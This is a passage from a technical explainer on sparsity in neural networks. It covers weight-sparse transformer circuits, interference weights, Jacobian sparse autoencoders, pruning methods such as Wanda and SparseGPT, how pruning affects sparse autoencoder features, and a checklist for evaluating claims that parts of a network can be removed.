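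In a comparison of a sparse and a dense model that predicted code equally well, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller at every target loss, averaged over the tasks. The circuits were sufficient for the tasks, because the model still did them with everything else frozen. They were also necessary, because freezing only the circuit severely damaged performance.

The factor of 16 refers to edges, although the search minimises the number of nodes. Counting edges favours sparse models somewhat. Between ten channels and ten neurons, a dense model's circuit has 100 edges, while a sparse model's has only 30 if each neuron reads three of the channels. The sparse circuit is easier to trace, which is the goal, but the factor of 16 doesn't mean it has 16 times fewer nodes.

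In a model of fixed size, reducing the number of nonzero weights makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same makes circuits smaller and predictions better. The percentage of zeros rises in both cases, so we can't tell from it which change the designers made. A report should therefore also give the number of nonzero weights.

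### Three circuits in detail

The quote-closing circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges and works in two steps. First, two neurons in the earliest feed-forward block respond to the token that opens the string. One is active for both types of quotation mark, so it detects that a string has begun. The other is positive for double quotes and negative for single quotes. Then an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where that signal determines which quotation mark comes next.

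The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of this circuit have 41 edges in all, of which the circuit uses 9. Someone who started from the weights, without knowing the task, would have 41 connections to check, and Gao and colleagues are optimistic that this would be feasible. They are less confident about the other two circuits they examined by hand:

| Circuit | Main components | Edges on those components | Edges per component | Tracing it without data from the task |
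|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 4 | 41 | 10 | probably possible |
| Remembering whether a variable is a set or a string | 7 | 100 | 14 | may be difficult |
| Counting nested brackets | 6 | 283 | 47 | likely to be difficult |

The researchers' simplified description of the bracket circuit leaves out 59 attention channels and neurons and 1,217 edges. The bracket and quote circuits come from different models, so the rows are not strictly comparable. They do show that a model with very few nonzero weights can still contain units with dozens of connections. Gao and colleagues chose these three tasks because they looked simple, and spent about a day of work on each circuit.

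The bracket circuit provides the best evidence that tracing connections leads to understanding, because it correctly predicted the model's mistakes. The circuit determines whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages a signal for open brackets over the whole preceding text, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. If this description is correct, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with a single bracket. Unmatched brackets in an earlier comment should raise the average and make the model close a flat list with two. Both predictions were correct. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, so the weakness isn't limited to models with sparse weights.

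### How much credit the weights deserve

Gao and colleagues' models also have the activation limit mentioned earlier, which leaves only 1 value in 4 nonzero. A neuron with eight connections therefore receives about two nonzero signals on a typical token. The limit makes a neuron's behaviour easier to follow regardless of how many weights it has.

The appendix helps separate the effects of weight sparsity and activation sparsity. With the number of nonzero weights and the model's size held constant, making the activations somewhat sparser improved the balance between prediction and circuit size, but making them much sparser worsened it. With the other two settings held constant, reducing the number of nonzero weights made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Both kinds of sparsity contribute, so "weight sparsity makes circuits 16 times smaller" overstates the effect of the weights, and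 an accurate claim would also mention the limit on activations.

Weight sparsity also affects activations that nobody constrained directly. The limit of 1 in 4 applies to what the blocks read from and write to the residual stream, not to the stream itself. Judging by its kurtosis, the stream still became sparser as the weights did. Kurtosis is 1 for the values (1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1) and 4 for (2, −2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). Both lists have the same variance, but the second concentrates it in two entries.

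Sparse weights also did not give every node a single meaning. In the quote circuit, only some nodes were monosemantic across the whole training distribution. For more complicated tasks, concepts were often spread over several nodes that also did other things, though much less so than in dense models.

A node with a single meaning can still be hard to describe if the strength of its activation matters. For example, one node in the bracket circuit needs at least three values to distinguish text outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list. Gao and colleagues tested how much activation strength matters by restricting each node in a circuit to two values, "off" and "on", and measuring how much task performance fell. At a fixed model size, circuits in models with more nonzero weights generally lost less performance under this restriction but were larger, so two reasonable measures of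 interpretability conflict.

The circuits may also not show what the model really does. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) replicates the main results but presents evidence that the circuits don't reflect the model's "true computations". Gao and colleagues acknowledge that mean ablation is an imperfect test and that their circuits fail a stricter one, which requires that any value a node normally takes can replace the frozen average.

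In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a weight-sparse version of GPT-2 Small, an older language model, as a baseline for their own method, with the activation limit switched off. On two of four tasks, the circuits behaved much as expected. On the other two, ablating the selected units had practically no effect on the model's preference for the right answer, or even strengthened it. Sparse weights might need sparse activations to produce good circuits, but the experiment also differed from Gao and colleagues' work in other ways. About 68% of the weights were zero instead of 99.9%, and the researchers ranked units by an estimate of their effect instead of learning which ones to keep. Gao and colleagues had found that such ranking gives much larger circuits than learned switches, so the poor results could come from the search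 method as well as the model.

### Why zeros make these models more expensive

Training and running the sparse models takes 100 to 1,000 times more computation than dense models of comparable ability. The fastest circuits on a graphics chip multiply whole blocks of numbers, including any zeros scattered through them. On Nvidia's H100 chip, these circuits perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. A program that skips individual zeros has to use the slower part, which Gao and colleagues found is worthwhile only when fewer than 1% of the weights are nonzero. During training, the update rule also uses values for all entries, including those that are set back to zero right after the update.

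The researchers therefore don't expect to build leading language models this way. Instead, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one and added "bridges", simple maps that translate the activations of one model into those of the other at each layer. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to apply the corresponding change to the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar edit, which made the model treat a line of code as one that should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Gao and colleagues describe these results as preliminary.

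### Explaining one weight at a time

A circuit explains what some weights do in one task, but the same weights may do other things elsewhere. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, looked for a description of each weight that holds on all of the model's text. They set a single weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then read those passages and wrote up to 100 short Python functions per weight to try to specify when the weight matters. A typical function checks whether the current token is "import" or "from".

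A good function applies where the weight matters and nowhere else. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0004. If restoring the weight only where the function applies removes 90% of this increase, the recovery is 0.9. If restoring it only where the function does not apply removes 10%, the inverse is 0.1. The score is the smaller of the recovery and one minus the inverse, here 0.9. A weight counts as interpretable if its best function scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of all tokens, because a function that applies everywhere would recover the whole effect without explaining anything.

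With 100 attempts per weight, some functions will fit the sample by luck. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore tested each selected function on text that had played no part in writing or selecting it. Their strictest measure uses ten separate samples and requires the average score to be reliably high:

| Model | Nonzero weights that pass on the original text | On one new sample | On ten new samples (strict test) |
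|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model from Drori | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model from Drori | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

On the original text, a dense model's success rate is more than half that of a sparse model, but most of this apparent success disappears on new text. In Pythia, only 47% of the variation in scores between weights reflects lasting differences between them, and the rest depends on which sample the researchers used. In the sparse models, about 85% to 90% of the variation reflects lasting differences.

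The two middle rows give the fairest comparison, because their models share an architecture and a training set of simple English stories. The model in the first row was trained on code, and Pythia on a broad mixture of text. Dense models have few weights with a large individual effect, which makes their weights harder to test. Sparse models did better even among weights of similar effect, so that difficulty alone doesn't explain the gap.

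One neuron in the first model responds mainly to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. The method found a separate function for each weight. Several depend on the number's length, with some mattering for one-digit numbers and others for two or three digits. The label "detects numbers" is correct for the neuron, but neither it nor a count of connections shows these differences. Some of the nine scores are unreliable because removing the weight hardly changes the loss.

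Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights fail the strict test. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also conclude that the great majority of all parameters have an explanation, but they count zeros as trivially explained. If 99% of weights are zero and 15% of the rest pass, 99.15% of all weights are "interpretable", but only 0.15 percentage points of that come from nonzero weights.

The functions specify when a weight matters but not what it contributes. They also use only nearby tokens and can't easily express conditions such as "inside an open string", so the method may have caused some of the failures. The choice of language model changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, but it didn't change the order of the four models.

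### From weights to connections between features

Connection sparsity means that each feature or unit directly affects only a few others. *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a short online post, calls this circuit sparsity and points out that weight sparsity implies it if we treat the neurons and residual channels as the features. Without that condition, the implication can fail. If a feature has direction d and a neuron reads the input with weights w, the connection strength is the dot product w · d, which can be nonzero for every feature even if w has only one nonzero entry.

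The number of nonzero weights a neuron has doesn't determine how many features it is connected to. If the input features are the eight rows of the Hadamard matrix H and the weight matrix is the identity, every neuron has one nonzero weight but is connected to all eight features. If the weight matrix is H instead, every neuron has eight nonzero weights but is connected to just one feature.

We might expect sparse features to have sparse connections, but superposition works against this. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, explain that when two layers hold features in superposition, the weights between the features end up in superposition too. The pentagon described earlier, with five features in two dimensions, is enough to show why. The network reconstructs its input as ReLU(WᵀWx + b), so the effective connections from the five input features to the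 five reconstructed ones are the entries of WᵀW:

```
 1.447   0.447  -1.171  -1.171   0.447
 0.447   1.447   0.447  -1.171  -1.171
-1.171   0.447   1.447   0.447  -1.171
-1.171  -1.171   0.447   1.447   0.447
 0.447  -1.171  -1.171   0.447   1.447
```

The task requires only the five connections on the diagonal, from each feature to itself. The other 20 are interference weights. With two dimensions, the network can't avoid all of them, because WᵀW has rank at most 2 and a diagonal matrix with five nonzero entries has rank 5. However sparse the features are, every feature will still have a connection to every other.

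As shown earlier, these extra connections do no harm when one feature is active at full strength, but features 1 and 2 each come out at 1.447 when both are active. Deleting the two connections between them would restore both to 1. Interference weights are therefore real connections, but the network would work better without them. They can't be deleted individually, because the network stores the 10 numbers in W rather than the 25 in WᵀW.

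A count of connections between features should arguably leave out interference weights, but these are hard to recognise. Olah and colleagues consider two definitions. One compares each connection with the value it would have without superposition, and the other measures how the loss changes if the connection is removed. Both take a lot of compute in large models. Two layers with 10 million features each, for example, have 100 trillion possible connections to test.

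Ignoring small connections takes less work but is unreliable. When Olah and colleagues compressed 128 features into 16 dimensions and gave them a more complicated task than reconstruction, useful and interfering connections overlapped in size. Comparing two networks trained from different random seeds can help tell them apart. In a simpler model with 100 features and 20 dimensions, the useful connections were clearly positive in both networks, while the interfering connections in one network were unrelated to those in the other. The researchers present these results as preliminary and ask readers to take them no more seriously than a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

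### Looking for sparse connections in a dense model

An ordinary sparse autoencoder is trained to use few latents per token, and nothing in its training encourages few connections between the latents of one layer and those of the next. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, added that aim. They train one autoencoder on the input of a feed-forward block and another on its output, and then measure how strongly each output latent responds to a small change in each input latent. These slopes form a matrix called the Jacobian:

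Jᵢⱼ = change in output latent i per unit of change in input latent j

The training loss adds up both reconstruction errors and a penalty on the slopes:

loss = input error + output error + (λ/k²) × (sum of all |Jᵢⱼ|)

Here k is the number of latents that each autoencoder keeps per token, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Farnik and colleagues measure the Jacobian's sparsity by looking only at entries between active latents and counting how many exceed a cut-off such as 0.01. They need a cut-off because the penalty makes entries small but not exactly zero. Counting zeros across the whole matrix would be misleading, because so few latents are active that almost every entry is zero even for ordinary autoencoders. With 32,000 latents on each side, the matrix has about a billion entries, but at k = 32 only 32 × 32 = 1,024 of them can be nonzero on a given token, which makes it at least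 99.9999% sparse.

On Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters, the penalty greatly reduced the number of large slopes. At a suitable λ, the autoencoders reconstructed activations nearly as well as ordinary autoencoders did, and their latents were about as easy to explain. Too strong a penalty made the reconstruction worse, almost entirely on the output side.

The researchers repeated the experiment on models with random weights. The Jacobians of trained models were substantially sparser, and the penalty had a larger effect on them. By contrast, Heap and colleagues found that explanations of individual latents often scored about the same for trained and random models. Sparse connections may therefore reveal something about what a model has learned that sparse latents alone do not.

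A slope describes only small changes. ReLU(a − 1) has a slope of zero at a = 0.5, but raising a to 3 changes the output from 0 to 2. Farnik and colleagues checked how often this matters by subtracting 1 from input latents, whose median activation was 2.5. In 97.7% of pairs, the output latent changed by almost exactly the amount the slope predicted. They still caution that a sparse Jacobian doesn't prove that the underlying connections are sparse.

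The Jacobian can also change from token to token, because the block between the two autoencoders isn't linear. A latent could have only three strong connections on each token but many in total, if the three differ between tokens. In a weight-sparse model, by contrast, a missing connection between two units is missing on every input. The Jacobian method has so far covered only one block at a time, and only the older type without gates.

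Yan and colleagues instead approximate each dense weight matrix by the product of two sparse ones, which is possible for the same reason that sparse steps can reproduce H. The intermediate values become new units with few connections on either side. In GPT-2 Small, circuits made of these units needed fewer edges than circuits from two exact factorisations with dense factors, so the saving comes from the sparse connections and not merely from splitting the matrix. Replacing the attention and feed-forward matrices throughout the model introduced larger errors, but retraining the nonzero entries reduced them. The retrained model predicted text about as well as a sparse-training baseline with the same number of nonzero weights, and took less than 1% as many tokens to produce.

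Finding a small circuit may not require any such reconstruction. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's ordinary neurons are as sparse a basis for tracing circuits as the latents of sparse autoencoders. A small circuit is therefore not evidence that a model has sparse weights.

Sparsity doesn't prove that an explanation is correct. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines a popular type of substitute network that uses sparsely active latents to imitate a model's feed-forward blocks. In a toy model whose workings were known, the substitute could replace a computation of several successive steps with a sum of single steps. Its output matched the original model's, but tracing its connections would have shown a shorter path than the one the model used.

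## Checking a claim that part of a network can be removed

Researchers use the word "pruning" for three different operations. Weight pruning permanently sets some weights to zero. Dynamic pruning skips the neurons that contribute little on the current token. In circuit research, pruning means holding most of a network's units constant during a test to find out which few are enough for one task.

| Operation | What changes | On which inputs | What a good result shows |
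|---|---|---|---|
| Weight pruning | some weights become zero | all inputs, permanently | the network works without these weights |
| Dynamic pruning | the program skips some neurons | one token at a time | this token needs few neurons |
| Circuit search | units outside the circuit keep a fixed value | inputs from one task, during the test | this task needs few units |

Only the first operation removes part of the network. Finding a small circuit for one task shows that this task doesn't need the rest of the network, but other tasks may. If 20 tasks each used a different 1% of the units, doing all of them would require 20% of the units.

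Freezing a unit at its average is also milder than deleting it. If a neuron outputs 5 on every input, freezing it changes nothing, but deleting it subtracts 5 times its column of V from the block's output. That is harmless only if someone adds the constant back as a bias.

### Why silent neurons can't simply go

In the T5-Base experiment described earlier, about 97% of neurons were inactive on an average token. That share of the network's neurons could be removed only if the same neurons were inactive on every token.

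Suppose that each neuron fires on 2.7% of tokens, independently of the others and of earlier tokens. The share of neurons that have fired at least once then rises quickly:

| Tokens processed | Neurons that have fired at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 10 | 24% |
| 100 | 94% |
| 200 | 99.6% |

Real neurons fire at very different rates, so the share rises more slowly. But every neuron in the T5-Base layer described earlier fired at least once in a sample of 409,600 tokens.

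Keeping a fixed set of neurons as large as the number that fire on each token doesn't help either. About 83 of a layer's 3,072 neurons fire on each token. Under the same assumptions, a fixed set of 83 would include only about two of the neurons that fire on a given token.

Firing counts can justify removing neurons that output zero on every input. In the earlier four-token table, only one neuron in four did so, although 62.5% of the outputs were zero.

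Luo and colleagues argue in an appendix that a high level of weight pruning easily harms performance because it drops the same parameters whatever the input, while dynamic pruning can choose different neurons for each token. This is why a neuron's inactivity on some tokens doesn't mean it can be removed. Their largest model reaches an activation sparsity of 93.52% without losing any parameters. The appendix supports the claim about harm with citations and doesn't include an experiment that compares deleting and skipping the same share of one model, so it doesn't show how much damage deletion would do.

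### Choosing which weights to delete

The simplest method, magnitude pruning, deletes the weights closest to zero. It ignores the inputs, although a small weight on a large input can matter more than a large weight on a tiny one. Wanda, a popular alternative, takes both into account:

score = |weight| × norm of the input that the weight multiplies

The norm is the square root of the sum of the input's squared values over a sample of text called calibration data. Wanda then deletes the lowest-scoring weights in each row of the matrix, so every neuron loses the same share of its weights.

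Suppose a neuron has four weights, and we want to delete two. The inputs are uncorrelated, and their typical size is the root mean square, which ranks them in the same order as the norm:

| Weight | Typical input size | Wanda score | Mean squared change if deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Magnitude pruning deletes the weights 1 and 0.5, which causes a mean squared change of 17 in the neuron's sum. Wanda deletes 3 and 0.5, which causes a mean squared change of only 1.09. In *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026) call the total of these changes over a layer the layer's perturbation energy.

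Papers call Wanda "activation-aware", a term that is easy to confuse with activation sparsity. Wanda uses activations to decide which weights to delete, but it doesn't set any activation to zero. After pruning, the neuron in the example still computes a sum on every token and may fire as often as before.

Wanda can even preferentially delete the outgoing weights of neurons that fire rarely. When it prunes V, the inputs are the neurons' outputs. A neuron that outputs 10 on one token in 100,000 has a typical size of about 0.03, while one that outputs 0.1 on every token has a typical size of 0.1. If their outgoing weights are equal, Wanda deletes the rare neuron's weights first, however important that neuron is on the tokens where it fires.

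How much Wanda can delete depends on the model. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) includes these perplexities on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles:

| Model | No pruning | 50% deleted | 60% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 14.6 | 18.4 | 26.5 | 101 | about 13,000 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 8.7 | 13.4 | 33.6 | 212 | about 18,000 |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.5 | 6.9 | 10.8 | 77 | 6,477 |

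OPT-1.3B uses ReLU, which tends to produce high activation sparsity, but the model breaks down long before Wanda has deleted 90% of its weights. ELSA, another method in the same comparison, kept the model's perplexity at 61 with 90% of the weights deleted. In the smaller OPT-125M, deleting half of the weights led to a perplexity of 39 with Wanda and 200 with magnitude pruning. A claim that a model can lose half of its weights is therefore incomplete without the pruning method.

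### Fewer weights and clearer units

Deleting unneeded weights might also make a network easier to understand, because there would be fewer connections to obscure what each unit does. But it might make the network harder to understand if the same concepts have to be represented with fewer weights. *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* (Frankle and Bau, 2019) tested both ideas on ResNet-50, an image classifier.

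In each round, they removed the 20% of remaining weights with the smallest magnitudes, reset the others to their values from early in training and retrained the network. After eight rounds 16.8% of the weights remained, and after ten rounds 10.7%. Pruning did not change the number of units, so the pruned networks could still have as many interpretable units as the original.

Frankle and Bau used network dissection to count interpretable units. This method compares the parts of an image where a unit is most active with the parts that people have labelled with a concept, such as a texture or an object. The unit counts as interpretable if the overlap is more than 5% of the combined area. This standard is lenient. For example, a unit that is active on 100 pixels passes if it shares 30 of them with a label covering 500, because the overlap is 30/570, or 5.3%. The other 70 pixels where the unit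 is active don't show the concept.

Among 2,048 units near the end of the network, the number that passed stayed about the same until only 16.8% of the weights remained. It then began to decline gradually, at the same point as the network's accuracy. Frankle and Bau describe the decline as slight until pruning had removed more than 90% of the weights. Pruning never increased the number of interpretable units.

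Although the total stayed stable, some individual units changed. After the researchers had deleted 89% of the weights, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable. About 70% of those, or about 56% of the original group, still matched the same concept. Retraining after each round could account for part of this change, since it gave the network a chance to learn new representations.

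These results are evidence against the idea that fewer weights make individual units clearer, at least in one image classifier. They don't contradict the finding of small circuits in networks trained with sparse weights. The main benefit there was that researchers had fewer connections to trace, and Frankle and Bau didn't measure connections. They also caution that the outcome might have been different if they had used ordinary fine-tuning, which gives a network less opportunity to change, or had deleted entire units.

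### A normal latent count in a damaged model

For language models, SAEs offer another way to look at the effects of pruning. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, deleted 20% to 60% of the weights in three small language models without retraining them. They then applied existing SAEs, trained on the unpruned Gemma models, to the pruned versions. For Gemma 3 1B, they obtained these results:

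| Weights deleted | Perplexity | L0 (latents) | Variance the SAE leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 11.4 | 1.1% |
| 30%, Wanda | 822 | 10.4 | 1.6% |
| 50%, Wanda | 34,020 | 11.0 | 2.4% |
| 30%, magnitude | 333 | 10.0 | 2.4% |
| 50%, magnitude | over 1,000,000 | 4.5 | 7.7% |

After Wanda removed half of the weights, the number of active latents was almost unchanged and the SAE still reconstructed the activations well. But the model's perplexity was 34,020, which is equivalent to guessing uniformly among 34,020 tokens.

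These results are compatible because neither L0 nor the reconstruction error depends on whether an activation belongs to the right text. Suppose pruning swapped the activations for two texts. The SAE would reconstruct both as well as before, using the same number of latents, but the model would continue each text as if it were the other.

Borobia and colleagues also trained new SAEs on each pruned model. For Gemma 3 1B, the unexplained variance fell from 37% before pruning to 24% after Wanda had deleted 60% of the weights, when the perplexity was above 110,000. The activations had become easier to describe while the model became useless. (These SAEs used TopK with k = 64, so their L0 was fixed in advance.)

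Making the weights sparser can raise or lower the number of active latents (L0), or leave it almost unchanged. In Gemma 2 2B, deleting half of the weights with Wanda raised L0 from 89 to 112, while magnitude pruning lowered it from 89 to 58.

The perplexities themselves may be unreliable. For Gemma 2 2B, Borobia and colleagues report 410 before pruning and 904 after Wanda deleted half of the weights. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* reports 8.7 and 13.4 on the same collection of articles. Borobia and colleagues call the 410 anomalous and suggest that their short passages of 256 tokens may partly explain it, but passage length seems unlikely to account for a factor of 47. Gupte and colleagues report 212 for the same model after Wanda pruning at 50%. Borobia and colleagues also write that Wanda consistently did better than magnitude pruning, but on Gemma 3 1B it did worse at 20%, 30% and 40%.

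The 34,020 may therefore partly reflect how they pruned or tested the model. Their results for Llama 3.2 1B look more plausible, rising from 17.7 to 53.1 when Wanda deleted half of the weights. The point about exchanged texts doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

### Do rare latents survive pruning?

The finding that Borobia and colleagues emphasise most is that rare latents survive pruning better than frequent ones. They compared the SAE trained on the unpruned model with the one trained on the pruned model. A latent counts as a survivor if it and a latent in the other SAE are each other's closest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The researchers then sorted the latents into five equal groups by how often they fire:

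| Model and pruning | Survivors in the rarest fifth | Survivors in the most frequent fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, magnitude, 30% | 76% | 15% |
| Gemma 3 1B, Wanda, 50% | 65% | 0.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B, Wanda, 30% | 87% | 55% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Wanda, 50% | 91% | 23% |

Borobia and colleagues suggest that frequent latents represent generic information and depend on weights that many features share, while rare latents depend on more specialised weights. If this is right, pruning preserves specialised features more than generic ones.

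Their main statistic, the rank correlation between firing rate and survival, is weaker than it looks because they calculated it from only five group averages. It was −1, the strongest possible value, in 11 of 17 conditions. This means that average survival fell from each group to the next as firing rate rose, but the drops could be small. Survival rates of 90%, 89%, 88%, 87% and 86% would also give −1. Five values can come in 120 orders, so the chance of a perfect order in either direction is 1 in 60. The 17 conditions also share three original models, so they aren't 17 independent tests. For individual latents, a formula based on firing rate and the percentage of deleted weights predicted survival correctly 69.5% of the time.

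The differences in the table are still too large to dismiss as noise, but pruning may not have caused them. When Borobia and colleagues trained SAEs with different random seeds on the same model, only 1.1% to 3.9% of the latents matched, compared with 50% to 80% between the unpruned model and mildly pruned ones. The researchers take this gap as confirmation that they are measuring real effects of pruning.

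The gap is instead suspicious. An SAE trained on altered activations shouldn't resemble the original SAE more closely than a second SAE trained on the original activations does, unless the first two have something else in common, most obviously their starting weights. Borobia and colleagues used seed 0 as the reference for all comparisons between models, and a seed normally determines the starting weights. They don't state whether the paired SAEs started with the same weights, so this explanation is an inference from their numbers.

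If the SAEs did start out identical, rare latents could match because training changed them less. With TopK, only latents that fire get a training signal. Training ran for 20,000 steps with at least 2,048 activations per step. At that minimum, a latent that fires on one token in 100,000 would have fired about 400 times in total, on about 2% of the steps. The average latent in the 9,216-latent Gemma 3 1B SAE fires on 0.7% of tokens, or about 14 times per step. Training would therefore have updated frequent latents far more often, and could have moved them further from their common starting point.

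Rare latents could also move quite far and still match. If two latents start in the same direction and then turn in unrelated directions, their cosine similarity is roughly the product of their similarities to the starting direction. This product stays above 0.7 if neither latent turns more than about 33 degrees. How far rare latents moved depends on details such as the optimiser, but one could check by comparing each latent with its starting direction.

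A better experiment would compare the unpruned model's SAE from seed 0 with a pruned model's SAE from seed 1. If rare latents still survived more often, shared starting weights couldn't be the reason. Stricter matching alone wouldn't rule out that explanation. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), Jedryszek and Crook count a latent as shared only if the encoder and decoder give the same pairing, but latents that had barely moved from a common start would also pass that test.

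SAEs trained with different seeds can capture some of the same structure even when few of their latents match. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose report that matched latents tend to have similar explanations, and that smaller SAEs trained on the same model agree more. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues found that latents that don't recur individually tend to lie in low-dimensional subspaces that do recur. Two SAEs may thus represent the same plane with different pairs of axes. Comparing such subspaces before and after pruning might reveal similarities that a count of matching latents misses.

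Borobia and colleagues also tested whether the latents that survive pruning affect the model's predictions more. They removed latents one at a time and measured how much the predictions changed. In the unpruned Gemma 3 1B, the average change was 0.695 for the 100 best-matched latents and 0.696 for the 100 worst-matched, so they conclude that survival doesn't predict importance.

However, their procedure replaces the model's activation with the SAE's reconstruction, which leaves 37% of the variance unexplained in this model. This error is the same whichever latent they remove, and it could account for nearly all of the 0.695. To isolate the effect of a latent, they would have to compare the result with a run that uses the reconstruction but keeps every latent.

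### When an SAE still works after pruning

If an SAE already exists for a model, it would be convenient to keep using it after pruning. Gupte and colleagues derive a limit on how much worse its reconstructions can become:

error after pruning ≤ error before pruning + (1 + L) × ε

Both errors are root mean squares, and ε is the square root of the perturbation energy. L is the largest possible change in the SAE's output per unit of change in its input. If pruning moves an activation by a distance of 1, the SAE's output moves by at most L, so the gap between the activation and the output grows by at most 1 + L. For example, if the error before pruning is 2, ε is 0.5 and L is 1.5, the error after pruning is at most 2 + (1 + 1.5) × 0.5 = 3.25.

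This explains why the pruning method matters. Magnitude pruning minimises the perturbation energy only if all inputs are equally large and uncorrelated. Wanda accounts for the size of the inputs but not for their correlations. If two inputs are always equal and have the weights 1 and −1, their contributions cancel, so deleting both weights doesn't change the output, but Wanda scores them as if each deletion did separate damage. SparseGPT accounts for both size and correlations.

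Gupte and colleagues tested all three methods on Gemma 2 2B, with half of the weights deleted and the SAEs unchanged. They used several measures, three of which appear below for the middle layers:

- The KL score measures how well the model's predictions survive when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) measures whether removing certain latents stops a classifier from relying on an irrelevant cue, such as gender when it should identify a profession.
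- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) measures whether removing the latents for one category impairs the recognition of that category without affecting others.

| Pruning method | KL score | SCR | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.989 | 0.305 | 0.042 |
| Magnitude | 0.964 | 0.130 | 0.009 |
| Wanda | 0.989 | 0.240 | 0.030 |
| SparseGPT | 0.987 | 0.210 | 0.026 |

Magnitude pruning lowered the KL score by only 2.5%, but SCR fell by 57% and TPP by 79%. Wanda left the KL score intact, but SCR still fell by 21% and TPP by 28%. So an SAE can reconstruct a pruned model's activations well enough to preserve its predictions, even though interventions on individual latents no longer work as they did before pruning.

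The theory accounts for only some of these results. SparseGPT caused less perturbation energy than Wanda in every group of layers, but Wanda preserved most of the SAE measures better. The middle layers had the lowest perturbation energy but were damaged the most. Gupte and colleagues attribute this to changes that accumulate from earlier layers, which a single layer's energy doesn't include.

The formula also gives only an upper limit, so a large perturbation energy doesn't prove that an SAE has stopped working. It requires a finite L, which rules out SAEs whose output can jump. For example, a JumpReLU latent with a threshold of 1 outputs 0 when its input is just below 1 and about 1 when it is just above. The SAEs in the Gemma 2 experiments use JumpReLU, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to them.

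An earlier paper, *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili, 2025), also found that SAEs trained on an original model work on its compressed version, though slightly less well than SAEs trained on the compressed model. Pruning the original SAE worked about as well as training a new one on the pruned model. Reusing an SAE is therefore a reasonable first step, but interventions on its latents need to be tested again on the pruned model.

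### A checklist for removal claims

1. **Identify the operation.** Find out whether the researchers deleted weights, skipped neurons token by token or froze units during one task. If the evidence is a count of silent neurons, ask how many were silent on every token and how large the sample was.
2. **Ask what the percentage refers to.** It may cover individual weights or whole neurons, and some layers may have lost far more than others. In Gemma 2 2B, Gupte and colleagues lowered the perplexity after pruning with Wanda from 212 to 148 by deleting fewer weights in the early layers and more in the later ones, at about the same average of 50%.
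3. **Check the result before pruning.** The same test should give a normal score for the intact model. A starting perplexity of 410 where others measure 8.7 is a reason to examine the test first.
4. **Look for retraining.** A network that retrains after each round of pruning can recover from losses that would ruin one that doesn't. The result then shows that a smaller network can learn the task, not that the deleted weights were idle in the original.
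5. **Compare the calibration data with the intended use.** Wanda keeps the weights that matter on its sample, which may not represent other languages or topics. *M-Wanda* (2025), a variant for multilingual models, lowered average perplexity by 2% to 14% compared with Wanda across 13 languages in six models, with half of the weights deleted.
6. **Test on more than one kind of text and task.** When Wanda deleted 65% of the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity rose 3.8-fold on WikiText-2 but 2.9-fold on two other collections, according to *TRIM* (2025). Dynamic pruning needs the same check. When Luo and colleagues skipped enough neurons to raise perplexity by 10%, average scores fell by 0.45 percentage points on common-sense questions and by 3.64 on reading comprehension.
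7. **Test interpretability separately.** A stable L0 or a low reconstruction error doesn't show that the model still works or that its latents have kept their meaning. If the claim is that particular latents survived, the comparison should use SAEs with different starting weights and include two SAEs trained on the unpruned model as a control.
8. **Ask what the removal saves.** As with the speedups discussed earlier, a percentage can't replace a measurement of time or memory.

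## Checking a claim about where a behaviour is located

A statement like "the model's French sits in a few places" can mean four different things, and each needs its own test:

| Claim | Test | What a positive result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Few neurons fire during the behaviour | Count the neurons above a stated cut-off, on inputs that show the behaviour and on similar inputs that don't | Whether the firing neurons contribute anything |
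| Few features carry it | Remove those features' directions, then keep only those directions, and measure the behaviour each time | How many neurons the features occupy |
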